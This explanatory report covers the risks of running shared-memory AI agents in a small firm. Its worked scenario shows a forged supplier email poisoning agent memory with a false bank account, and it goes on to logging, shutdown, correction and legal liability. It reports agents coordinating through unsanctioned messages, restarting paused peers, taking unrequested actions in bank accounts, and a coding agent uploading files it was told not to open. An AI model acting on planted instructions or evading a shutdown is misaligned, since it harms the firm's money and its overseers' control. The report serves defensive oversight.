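Suppose the four agents share one memory and the manager hasn't barred bank details from it. On Monday 14 December an email arrives that claims to come from Hallam Print, one of the studio's suppliers. It gives a new account number ending in 9082. The real number ends in 3306. By Thursday the false number has led to six items:

| Item | What it is | Who made it | Made from |
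|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory entry: "Hallam Print's new account ends in 9082" | Inbox agent | Monday's email |
| 2 | Memory entry: "Pay Hallam Print to 9082" | Expenses agent | Item 1 |
| 3 | Memory entry: "Hallam Print changed banks in December" | Coordinator | Item 1 |
| 4 | Memory entry: a list of six suppliers to pay, with account numbers | Expenses agent | Item 2 |
| 5 | Email giving the studio's outside accountant the new number | Inbox agent | Item 2 |
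| 6 | Hallam Print's unpaid invoice, with 3306 changed to 9082 | Expenses agent | Item 2 |

On Friday the manager compares the payment list with the printed invoices, notices the wrong number and deletes item 1. Three memory entries that the agents made from it remain, along with an email in the accountant's inbox and a changed invoice. If she asks next week where to pay Hallam Print, the expenses agent can still answer 9082.

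Searching the memory for "9082" wouldn't find everything either. Item 3 doesn't contain the number, but it is false and would make a second forged email about Hallam Print's new bank more believable. Monday's email is also still in the mailbox, where the inbox agent could reread it and save the number again.

### What the log has to contain

For each of the six items, the manager has to know which agent acted, who asked for it, which memory entry the agent used and which login it used. For the changed invoice, a complete log would give these answers:

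| Question | What the log needs | Answer for item 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | An identifier that stays the same if someone renames the agent | The expenses agent |
| Who asked for it? | The message or routine that started the work, and every handoff after it | The Thursday bills routine, which the manager set up |
| Which memory did it use? | The identifier and version of each entry in the agent's context | Item 2, first version |
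| Which login did it use? | The account, and the session or token | The manager's session in the bookkeeping service |

She also needs to know when the change was made and what the old and new values were so that she can undo it. To learn why nothing stopped it, she needs to know which person, rule or automated reviewer allowed it.

Memory is the hardest part to log. The log has to record retrievals as well as saved entries, because a history of saved entries would show that the expenses agent wrote item 2 but not that it retrieved item 2 on Thursday. A record of the retrieval shows that the entry was in the agent's context when it acted, but not whether the agent used it. If no other entry in the context contained 9082, the manager can still be fairly sure that the number came from item 2.

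The log should also cover messages between agents, including those outside the channels the operator set up. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI test agents and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, showed that agents can coordinate harmful work through unsanctioned messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Decoder reports that the incident arose in testing with OpenAI's internal agents, not in a product like Grok Bot. At the design firm, any file in the common workspace could serve as a message, so the manager should check the workspace as well as the chats.

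### Why the bookkeeping service can't tell the agents apart

The bookkeeping service keeps its own history, which might show that the studio manager changed the account number from 3306 to 9082 at 14:32 on Thursday. But all four agents share her session, so she or any of the four agents could have made the change recorded under her name.

An internet address belonging to Grok Bot's computers would suggest that an agent made a change, but it wouldn't show which agent. If the user routes the agents' traffic through her own desktop, she loses even that clue.

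Tracing an action to a named member of the team, as xAI promises, doesn't help here because the manager already knows whose account was used and needs to know which agent to correct.

She can try to match times. If the agent product's log shows the expenses agent opening that invoice at 14:31, that agent probably made the change recorded a minute later. The match is weak evidence if two agents were using the bookkeeping service at once, or if the two clocks disagree. A user account with limited permissions for the expenses agent would at least separate the agents' changes from the manager's own.

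### What Grok Bot records

Grok Bot has two logs, both available only to Enterprise customers. The audit log covers administrative events such as creating a Bot, authorising an app or changing a routine. Action Recording covers what the Bots did. It is off by default, and Cursor keeps its records for 90 days.

With Action Recording on, each record identifies the Bot, and xAI says the log shows whether Auto Review, the user or another check allowed an action. For work in a browser, the log keeps the page's title and address, the number of actions and screenshots, and the length of the session. It doesn't keep the screenshots themselves, the clicks or the typed text. The manager could learn that the expenses agent visited the invoice page and did something there, but not that it typed 9082. The log also drops the part of a web address after the question mark, which in some services identifies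 the invoice.

A connected app can leave a better record. According to Cursor's *OpenTelemetry Export*, Enterprise teams can opt in to receive the inputs and results of a Bot's connector calls, along with users' prompts and the Bot's replies. If the expenses agent had changed the invoice through a connector, this record could have included the account number. That is a good reason to prefer connectors for accounts where a mistake could cost money.

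Handoffs between agents are harder to follow. Cursor's *OpenTelemetry Export Wire Reference* defines a field that identifies the user-facing request an action serves. This works for subagents, the temporary helpers a Bot starts for part of a task, but for other work the field only repeats the identifier of the Bot's current turn. If the coordinator messages the expenses agent, the field apparently won't identify the manager's original request to the coordinator. Records of sent messages also omit the text and the recipient, so the manager would have to compare times or read both Bots' chats.

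The reference lists an event for reading a skill but none for reading or saving a memory entry, though a save might appear as an ordinary tool call. An administrator can check by asking a Bot to remember a harmless fact and then looking for it in the log. The records also don't yet show which version of a skill the Bot read, so someone who later edits a faulty skill may not be able to tell which runs used the old version.

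Cursor marks each record as either observed by its own systems or reported by the Bot's computer, and describes the second kind as best-effort. By default, Bots can run commands with full administrator rights on that computer, so investigators should confirm its reports elsewhere before relying on them.

A team that records more content will understand mistakes better, but it also creates another copy of client letters and applicants' pay demands. It should keep that copy where no agent can read or change it, and let only a few people open it.

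If the design firm has a smaller plan, it gets neither log. The manager can still read the Bots' chats, the sent mail and the websites' own histories. xAI's *Skills and routines* says the app also keeps the 20 most recent run records for each routine. That covers four weeks for a routine that runs every weekday, but only 100 minutes for one that runs every five minutes. To partly make up for the missing logs, she can have the expenses agent write its source in the notes field of each bill, for example "account number from email of 14 December". The agent could record the wrong source, but on Friday the note would have led her to the forged email.

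### Stopping the agents

Closing the app or the laptop doesn't stop Grok Bot, and hiding a Bot from the sidebar doesn't stop its routines. When something has gone wrong, the manager should work through these steps in order:

1. Pause every agent, including those that seem uninvolved. In Grok Bot she can tell each one in its own chat to stop. This also closes any approval card open in that chat, which might otherwise wait there until someone pressed "Allow".
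2. End the sessions and revoke the tokens. She signs out of the websites, removes saved logins, disconnects the apps and withdraws their authorisation in the services themselves.
3. Cancel the scheduled routines by pausing them, along with those that start from an email, a Slack message or a call from another program.
4. Freeze the memory. If the product has a read-only setting, she uses it. Otherwise, she copies what each agent has saved and gives the agents no new work.
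5. Preserve the logs. She copies the chats, run histories and website histories to a place the agents can't reach.
6. Repair the damage.

If she pauses only the expenses agent, another agent can restart it without any person's involvement. The coordinator may notice that the weekly report is missing and message the expenses agent, which wakes it. The coordinator could also ask the expenses agent to recreate the paused routine, since Bots can set up and change routines from a chat. Auto Review checks changes to routines, but this one would look reasonable.

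A message telling a Bot to stop is also only an instruction, so the second step is still necessary. While the session is open, an agent that missed the message, or that the manager forgot to message, can keep changing invoices. An Enterprise administrator can stop the Bots on the manager's computer by terminating it. But xAI says the disk survives and the next session starts a fresh computer from it, and termination doesn't remove access. The administrator should assume that a routine could start that session.

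If a routine triggered by incoming email stays active, whoever sent the forged message can start it by sending another. xAI says such routines run by default only for senders who pass standard email authentication. These checks can help show that a message came from the domain it claims, but a fraudster can register a similar domain name.

If the memory isn't frozen, an agent may summarise item 4 into a new entry while the manager is still listing the old ones. Personal Bots in Grok Bot have no memory screen, so she has to ask each Bot what it remembers, and it may save something new during that conversation. With the sessions closed and the tokens revoked, the Bot can still answer but can't act in the firm's accounts.

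Preserving the logs matters because the obvious responses to an agent's mistake destroy evidence. Deleting the Bot that made the mistake permanently erases its conversations, memory and routines, but its files and browser sessions can remain on the shared computer, so the manager might leave its access in place. Resetting the conversation is no better, since it clears the chat history and keeps the memory, according to xAI.

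If she starts with the repair, the agents may undo it. She could change the invoice back to 3306 at four o'clock, and at five the expenses agent could rely on item 2 and change it to 9082.

xAI gives a different order for removing access when a project ends, starting with routines and then signing out of websites. That suits a planned clean-up. In an emergency, a routine due tomorrow morning can wait ten minutes, but an open session is dangerous immediately.

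The manager can't stop the recruiting agent herself if it runs under her colleague's account. The firm should keep a list, stored outside the agents' computer, of every agent, account and routine and the person who can stop each one. Occasionally rehearsing a shutdown would show whether the list is still complete.

### Finding and correcting every copy

With the agents stopped, the manager can correct the six items:

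1. She phones Hallam Print, using a number from an old invoice and not from the email, and confirms that the account ends in 3306. If anyone has already paid 9082, she calls the studio's bank before doing anything else.
2. She lists everything that the agents made from item 1. This gives her items 2 and 3. She then does the same for those two, which gives her items 4, 5 and 6. She repeats this until a round finds nothing new.
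3. She corrects the two outside effects first, because they could still cause a payment. She restores the invoice from the printed copy, phones the accountant and follows up with a written correction.
4. She deletes items 1, 2 and 3. Item 4 also contains five correct account numbers, so if the firm still needs the list, she checks it and moves it to the bookkeeping service before deleting the entry.
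5. She moves Monday's email out of the mailbox to a place where no agent can read it, and keeps it as evidence.
6. Before restoring access, she asks each agent in a new chat how to pay Hallam Print and whether the company has changed banks.

The second step is easy only if the memory records its sources. MemLineage, the system by Ouyang and Hou, records them and stores a fingerprint of the source data, which is a short code computed from the original. The manager could use the fingerprint to confirm that Monday's email was the source, but she couldn't reconstruct the email from it. A digital signature alone would prove that the expenses agent wrote item 2, but not that item 1 led to it.

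Each entry links back to its sources, but the manager has to work forwards from the false entry. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tested only the backward direction in MemClaw. To find every entry derived from the false one, software has to search the rest of the memory for links to it, and it will miss any derived entry whose link is missing. It also has to connect entries to actions, or it will find item 4 but miss the email and the invoice.

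Without links, she can search for both "9082" and "Hallam Print". The second search finds item 3, along with many correct entries about the printer. Neither search would find an entry such as "Use the printer's new account", so she should also read everything the agents saved or sent about payments since Monday.

Restoring the whole memory to Sunday's version would be faster. It would remove all four false entries at once, but also everything correct the agents saved during the week. That loss is small if the shared memory holds only a time zone, an address and some closing days. However, restoring the memory would not affect the email or the invoice, and the inbox agent could save the false number again if Monday's email were still in the mailbox.

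She should avoid saving a corrected number in the agents' memory as a replacement. Bank details belong in the bookkeeping service, and a memory system that rejects near-duplicates, as MemClaw did, might discard the correction.

No setting can undo an email that the accountant has read. xAI likewise says that approvals control the proposed action but don't reverse completed work. The manager can only limit what happens next, so she should phone the accountant rather than rely on a second email that might go unread.

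When she restarts the agents, she should begin with one that has no access to money and restore routines one at a time. An interrupted job may be half done. If the expenses agent had entered three of five bills before she stopped it, running the job again could duplicate those three. She should check for unfinished work before rerunning a job, and have the agent look for an existing bill before it enters one. The "Test" button on a routine does real work in the connected accounts, so she shouldn't treat it as a simulation.

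### What the vendors document

eWeek reported when Grok Bot launched in August 2026 that SpaceXAI had published no documentation specific to the Bots on action logs, rollback or the deletion of long-term memory. This didn't prove that the product lacked them, only that a buyer couldn't tell. Three weeks later xAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) announced audit controls, and the company has since described its logs in detail.

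It is more useful to a buyer when a vendor says that a feature is missing. xAI now states that customers can't restore an individual computer to a chosen earlier point. They can reset it, but this rebuilds it from the last saved data, which may include the mistake. The buyer therefore knows that it needs its own copies of important files.

The table compares Grok Bot with the memory service in Claude Managed Agents. "Not described" means the relevant xAI guides or Anthropic's launch post don't mention the feature, so a buyer would have to ask the company whether it exists.

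| Function | Grok Bot | Claude Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Log of actions | Documented, for Enterprise only and off by default | Changes to memory documented |
| Source of a memory entry | Not described | Documented: the agent and session it came from |
| Replay | Documented absence in Action Recording: no screenshots, clicks or typed text | Tracing what an agent learned documented; replay of its actions not described |
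| Rollback | Documented absence for a computer; not described for memory | Documented for memory |
| Deletion of a memory | Documented, by asking the Bot | Documented, including removal from the history |
| Pausing all agents at once | Not described for one user's Bots; administrators of Enterprise teams can terminate many users' computers | Not described |

For memory, Anthropic documents much more of what the manager would need to trace items 1 to 4. The service is in public beta and these are Anthropic's own claims, so a developer should test them. One test is to plant a harmless false entry, let two agents summarise it and try to find every copy. Removing an entry from the history also removes evidence, so the developer should copy the entry first. Rolling back the memory wouldn't change an invoice in another company's service.

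Claude Cowork, which works through Anthropic's desktop app, labels every event with the identifier of the prompt that triggered it, so investigators can filter for everything that followed from one request. Event numbers restart when a session resumes, so they have to sort by time first. According to Anthropic, current versions don't export prompts, Claude's responses or tool inputs by default, so an organisation that wants to see which account number Claude entered has to turn on content capture beforehand.

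Enterprise administrators can turn Grok Bot off for everyone without deleting the computers, but xAI states that the Teams plan has no such switch. A small firm on the Teams plan has to rely on its own list of agents, accounts and routines. Before connecting the bookkeeping service, the firm should ask the vendor in writing whether one person can pause all the Bots at once and whether anyone can restore a Bot's memory to an earlier date.

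## Assigning responsibility among users, operators, vendors and websites

Pausing the agents or restoring their memory won't bring back money that has already left the firm's bank account. Suppose the studio manager had let the expenses agent pay bills of up to $5,000 through the firm's online bank without asking her. An email arrives from an address that resembles Hallam Print's, with an invoice for $4,800 and a claim that the studio's owner has already agreed to it. The inbox agent mistakes this claim for the owner's approval and leaves a note in the shared workspace: "Hallam Print, $4,800, approved by owner." Based on the note, the expenses agent pays the account listed on the invoice. By the time the real Hallam Print says it never sent an invoice, the fraudster has emptied the account.

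The fraudster owes the firm the money, but the firm will probably never find him, so someone else has to bear the loss.

| Party | What it controlled | What it knew or could have known | What it promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager, as operator | Which accounts the agents could open and whether they could pay alone | Strangers write to the mailbox, and xAI advises explicit limits on purchases | To keep to the bank's and the vendor's terms |
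| The vendor | The model, the shared computer and the automated reviewer | Models sometimes take a stranger's claim for an instruction | Whatever its contract commits it to |
| The bank | Whether to let an agent in, and how closely to check a new payee | The firm had never paid this account before | To carry out payments that the firm authorised |

In a larger firm, the user might be an employee who only told the expenses agent to "clear this week's bills". She controlled little beyond the wording of her request, and employers are generally responsible to outsiders for mistakes that staff make in their work.

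### Three answers to who should pay

One answer is that the deployer, the firm that put the agents to work, is responsible. The manager chose the product, connected the bank and let an agent make payments on its own, and only the studio knew which invoices it was expecting. If the agents had harmed a client instead, the client would have dealt only with the studio and couldn't have inspected the vendor's software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements and ordered the airline to compensate him.

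Others would hold the vendor responsible, because only the vendor can repair the design. The manager can't give each Grok Bot its own computer, or make sure that a note correctly records who approved an invoice. If SpaceXAI fixed either problem, it would protect every customer, including those who never read the documentation. Small firms are also poorly placed to find such faults. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, as saying that "very few deployers of AI know how to test that AI well". According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, Amazon has argued in court for a version of this view, saying that a shopping agent's actions belong to the developer whose servers determine the agent's next step.

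A third answer divides the loss according to who could have prevented each part of it. The EU's AI Act follows this approach by giving separate duties to the companies that provide AI systems and those that deploy them. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance from January 2026, recommends that organisations allocate responsibility among everyone involved before they deploy agents. This approach seems fairest in principle, but it is expensive. The legal fees for dividing a $4,800 loss could easily exceed the loss itself, and each party can identify something that another should have done.

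Loss records could help choose between these answers. If careful operators of a product lose money nearly as often as careless ones, the operator's choices matter little and the vendor should pay more. If most losses occur where operators ignored a clear warning, the operators should bear them. If losses fall after a vendor's fix although no customer changed a setting, the vendor could have prevented those losses by making the fix sooner. However, vendors hold much of this data and have little reason to publish it.

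Without that evidence, it seems right to let outsiders claim from the deployer, and to let the deployer recover from the vendor any losses the product's design caused. The studio would then bear most of the $4,800, since its manager allowed payments without approval. The vendor would be responsible for more of it if the vendor had told her through the product that such payments would be checked, and the product had then failed to check them.

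### Grok Build and harm that customers couldn't see

The case against the deployer is much weaker when the customer had no way to know about the problem. In July 2026 a security researcher known as cereblab recorded what Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding agent, was sending over the network. According to the findings, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, Grok Build sent SpaceXAI the contents of the files it read, including an unredacted file of secret keys. It also uploaded the whole repository (the project's code and its full change history), regardless of which files the agent had read.

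In one test, Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information*. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* reports that the upload included files the agent had been told not to open, and that the company had marketed the tool as not transmitting code. The software company Hyrax adds in a blog post, *Grok Build CLI Uploaded Your Entire Git Repo to xAI* (2026), that the opt-out setting didn't stop the uploads and the installation guide didn't mention them. If that is right, a customer could have read the guide and opted out, and still had their code uploaded.

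Customers could have limited the damage by keeping passwords out of their project folders. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, cites a user who ran the tool in a home folder and reported that it uploaded login keys, a password database, photos and videos. But customers couldn't fix the tool themselves. Soon after a researcher published findings about the uploads, they appeared to stop without anyone installing an update, which suggests that SpaceXAI changed something on its own servers. The vendor's apparent ability to fix a problem that customers couldn't fix clearly favours holding the vendor responsible here.

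Elon Musk, SpaceXAI's chief executive, promised that the company would delete everything customers had uploaded. Axios says it is unclear how customers could verify this. They may also need to replace any exposed keys, because deleting the uploads doesn't protect keys that someone has already copied. SpaceXAI then published Grok Build's code. Outsiders can now inspect the tool, but they can't tell from the code what happened to the earlier uploads.

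This incident doesn't show that Grok Bot, a different product, copies customers' files in the same way, but a customer would find it harder to check whether it does. The researcher could watch the traffic leaving an ordinary computer, whereas Grok Bot works on a virtual machine in Cursor's cloud. Monitoring traffic from inside that machine wouldn't reveal what the company copies from the underlying disk.

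Perplexity, an AI search company, faces a similar accusation about its web browser, Comet. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, users make the as yet unproven claim that Comet kept collecting the addresses of websites they visited after they had switched collection off, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*.

### Who bears the $4,800 under current law

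An AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense of a person who acts for another. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US case law that courts often consult, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even if it malfunctions unexpectedly. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. So if the expenses agent had mistakenly ordered $4,800 of printing from the real Hallam Print, the studio would probably have to pay, unless the printer had reason to know the order was a mistake.

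The false invoice creates no such debt, because Hallam Print did no work. The studio hopes its bank will return the money. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code contains the main rules for transfers from US business accounts. If the bank and the customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the bank can generally treat a payment as the customer's even if the customer didn't authorise it. The customer can avoid the loss by proving that the payment came neither from someone entrusted with its payments nor from someone who got in through a source it controlled. The studio could hardly prove this, because its own agent used the manager's session. It also doesn't help that the account wasn't Hallam Print's, because the receiving bank may generally rely on the account number unless it knows the name doesn't match.

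People with personal accounts have more protection, but it may not cover an agent's mistake. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers. It doesn't protect her against transfers by a person she gave her login to, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. The bank has a good argument whether the agent counts as a tool, in which case she arguably made the transfer herself, or as a person she gave her login to, but courts have yet to settle the question. In the EU, a bank must normally refund payments that the customer didn't consent to, and it is similarly unclear how far a general permission to an agent counts as consent.

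A claim against the vendor would have to rely on the contract or on negligence, and the law on negligence by AI agents is largely undeveloped. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But it compensates individuals for injuries, damaged property and lost private data, not a firm for a misdirected payment.

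### When the agents mix people's data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives more protection to people whose data the agents hold. If the studio were in the EU, it would normally be the "controller" of its applicants' data, because it decides why and how to use the data. The vendor would normally be a "processor", which may use the data only on the studio's instructions. If the vendor used the data for its own purposes, such as training models, it would be a controller for that use.

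The studio generally can't reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. A shared memory makes it easy to do this by accident. If the inbox agent found the designer's salary demand in that memory and mentioned it to her employer, she could claim compensation. Each controller or processor that bears some responsibility for the harm is liable to her for all of it, and the one that pays can recover the others' shares. So she doesn't have to work out whether the studio's settings or the vendor's software did more to cause the leak. This rule is a good model for other harms to outsiders, because they can rarely see how the agents work.

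The UK's Information Commissioner's Office said in its January 2026 report on agentic AI that organisations remain responsible for data protection in the agents they develop or deploy.

The AI Act classes systems that filter or evaluate job applicants as high-risk and adds duties for them. The studio's recruiting agent tracks applicants and schedules interviews, so it probably falls outside this class. If the manager had it rank candidates, the studio would have to assign a competent person to oversee it and keep the logs under the studio's control for at least six months. Cursor keeps its records of what Bots did for about half that time. The Act could also treat the studio as a provider, with heavier duties, if it put a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. An amendment has postponed the duties for recruitment systems to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital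 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. A court may later use voluntary standards as evidence of what a careful firm would have done, but the standards don't determine who pays for harm.

### Websites that refuse agents

Websites have customers and income to protect, and some don't want other companies' agents at all. On 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a warning that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had accepted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse.

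Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' logins. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* quotes Meta's reply that Muse can use stored credentials without seeing them. Meta also says that Muse asks for confirmation before sensitive actions and that a second agent checks what Muse sends online, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*.

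Amazon has a legitimate security reason to want to know which visitors are software, and a commercial reason to keep people on its own pages. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet's agent degraded the shopping experience, for example by not offering to add an item to an existing delivery. Perplexity replied that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon's own shopping agent buys from other shops. Amazon says that this agent identifies itself and that brands can opt out, which is at least the standard it asks of Meta.

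Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's site. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. The dispute was about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers.

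That conclusion depended on how Comet works, as Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains. The browser runs on the user's own computer and communicates with Amazon. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next, but those servers never contact Amazon's. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, reports that the judges called the agent "a tool, not a person". They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for using agents. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief urging the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

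The ruling helps Perplexity, but it may leave users more exposed because it treats them as the ones who accessed the site. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could bring claims against users. The court declined to decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, such as a negligence claim.

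Grok Bot's vendor may not be able to rely on the same reasoning. Its browser runs in Cursor's cloud, so a computer that the company operates does contact the website. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested an analogy for Comet in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity enters Amazon's computers, according to a news report on Stockopedia. The court didn't adopt that analogy for Comet, but it seems to fit a cloud-based agent better.

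The case is still open, and no court has yet decided whether Perplexity is liable. The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, which accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December the judge cut some of the claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

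The design firm's manager should find out whether the job board allows agents. If the board's terms forbid them, it may close the firm's account in the middle of a hiring round, whatever the courts decide about Perplexity.

### Banks that can't tell who is logged in

Mother Jones, citing Axios, reports that major US banks have found agents in their customers' accounts, some of them doing things the customers hadn't asked for. One senior bank official said banks have difficulty telling agents apart, or telling an authorised agent from a rogue one. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* describes agents that phoned a bank and took actions on their own because they treated those actions as necessary for the task. Grok Bots can also phone US businesses, so blocking them from a bank's website may not be enough.

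Older fraud tools look for signs of software, such as unusual typing rhythms or mouse movements. They may therefore block an agent that the customer authorised, according to Banker & Tradesman's *AI Agent Shoppers Challenge Lenders’ Fraud-Fighting Tools, Experts Say*. Newer products try to identify the agent and whom it acts for. A report cited in Biometric Update's *AI agent identity takes shape across fraud detection and access controls* ranks transfers and changes of payee as the riskiest actions an agent can start. But even a bank that recognises the expenses agent can't tell whether the owner approved Hallam Print's invoice.

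JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America are restricting automated agents, and many banks allow certain AI tools only to read account data. The banks also worry about losses, because it is still unclear who is responsible when an agent's activity goes wrong, according to TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*. Bank policies often require customers to log in themselves. If the studio's bank has such a rule, the manager broke it by giving the agent her session, which would weaken any claim for the $4,800. The expenses agent needed only read access to record what the firm spent, and with that access it couldn't have paid the false invoice.

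### What vendors' terms leave to the customer

Whether the vendor covers the studio's loss will depend largely on the contract, and software companies commonly cap what they will pay. In 2025 OpenAI's consumer terms set the cap at $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Anthropic's consumer terms that year used a similar formula but counted only six months. A customer who paid $40 a month could have recovered at most $480 from OpenAI or $240 from Anthropic, a tenth or a twentieth of the $4,800 loss. Business contracts can differ, and vendors revise their terms, so the manager has to read the version she is accepting.

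Terms also determine what the vendor may do with data. Amazon said in its letter that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for data security. Amazon was preparing to sue, so a buyer should check the terms rather than rely on Amazon's description. After the Grok Build uploads, SpaceXAI said that it never retains code from customers with zero-data-retention agreements, but it didn't give other customers that assurance. Even such an agreement may not last. Axios reports that Anthropic began keeping user data for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days for safety work, although several business customers had zero-retention agreements.

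### What to settle in writing before launch

The manager can settle most of the uncertain points before the agents start work, though a small firm may have to accept a vendor's standard terms. If the vendor won't accept liability for payments, the manager has another reason not to give the agents access to the bank account.

| With whom | What to settle |
|---|---|
| The vendor | Whether SpaceXAI or Cursor is the contracting party; the cap on liability, and whether it is higher for data leaks; what the company copies, how long it keeps it and how it proves deletion; how much notice it gives before changing these terms |
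| The bank | Whether an agent may log in, even just to read; whether a second person can confirm each new payee; whom to call about a suspicious payment |
| Other websites | Whether they allow agents, and whether an agent must identify itself |
| The insurer | Whether fraud cover applies when the fraudster deceived software and not an employee |
| Staff | Who may give the agents tasks, who approves payments, and who can stop each agent |
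| Applicants and clients | What the studio tells them about agents handling their data, and whom they can ask to correct or delete it |

The contract with the vendor should also cover evidence. After the false payment, the studio would need the email from its own mailbox, the login record from the bank and the agents' activity from Cursor. HaystackID, an electronic-evidence company, notes that records of what an agent did may be split among the user's device, the user's account and the AI provider's systems. Since Cursor doesn't keep its action records for long, the manager should ask for a written commitment that, from the day she reports a loss, the vendor will preserve whatever records it holds and give her a copy by a fixed date.
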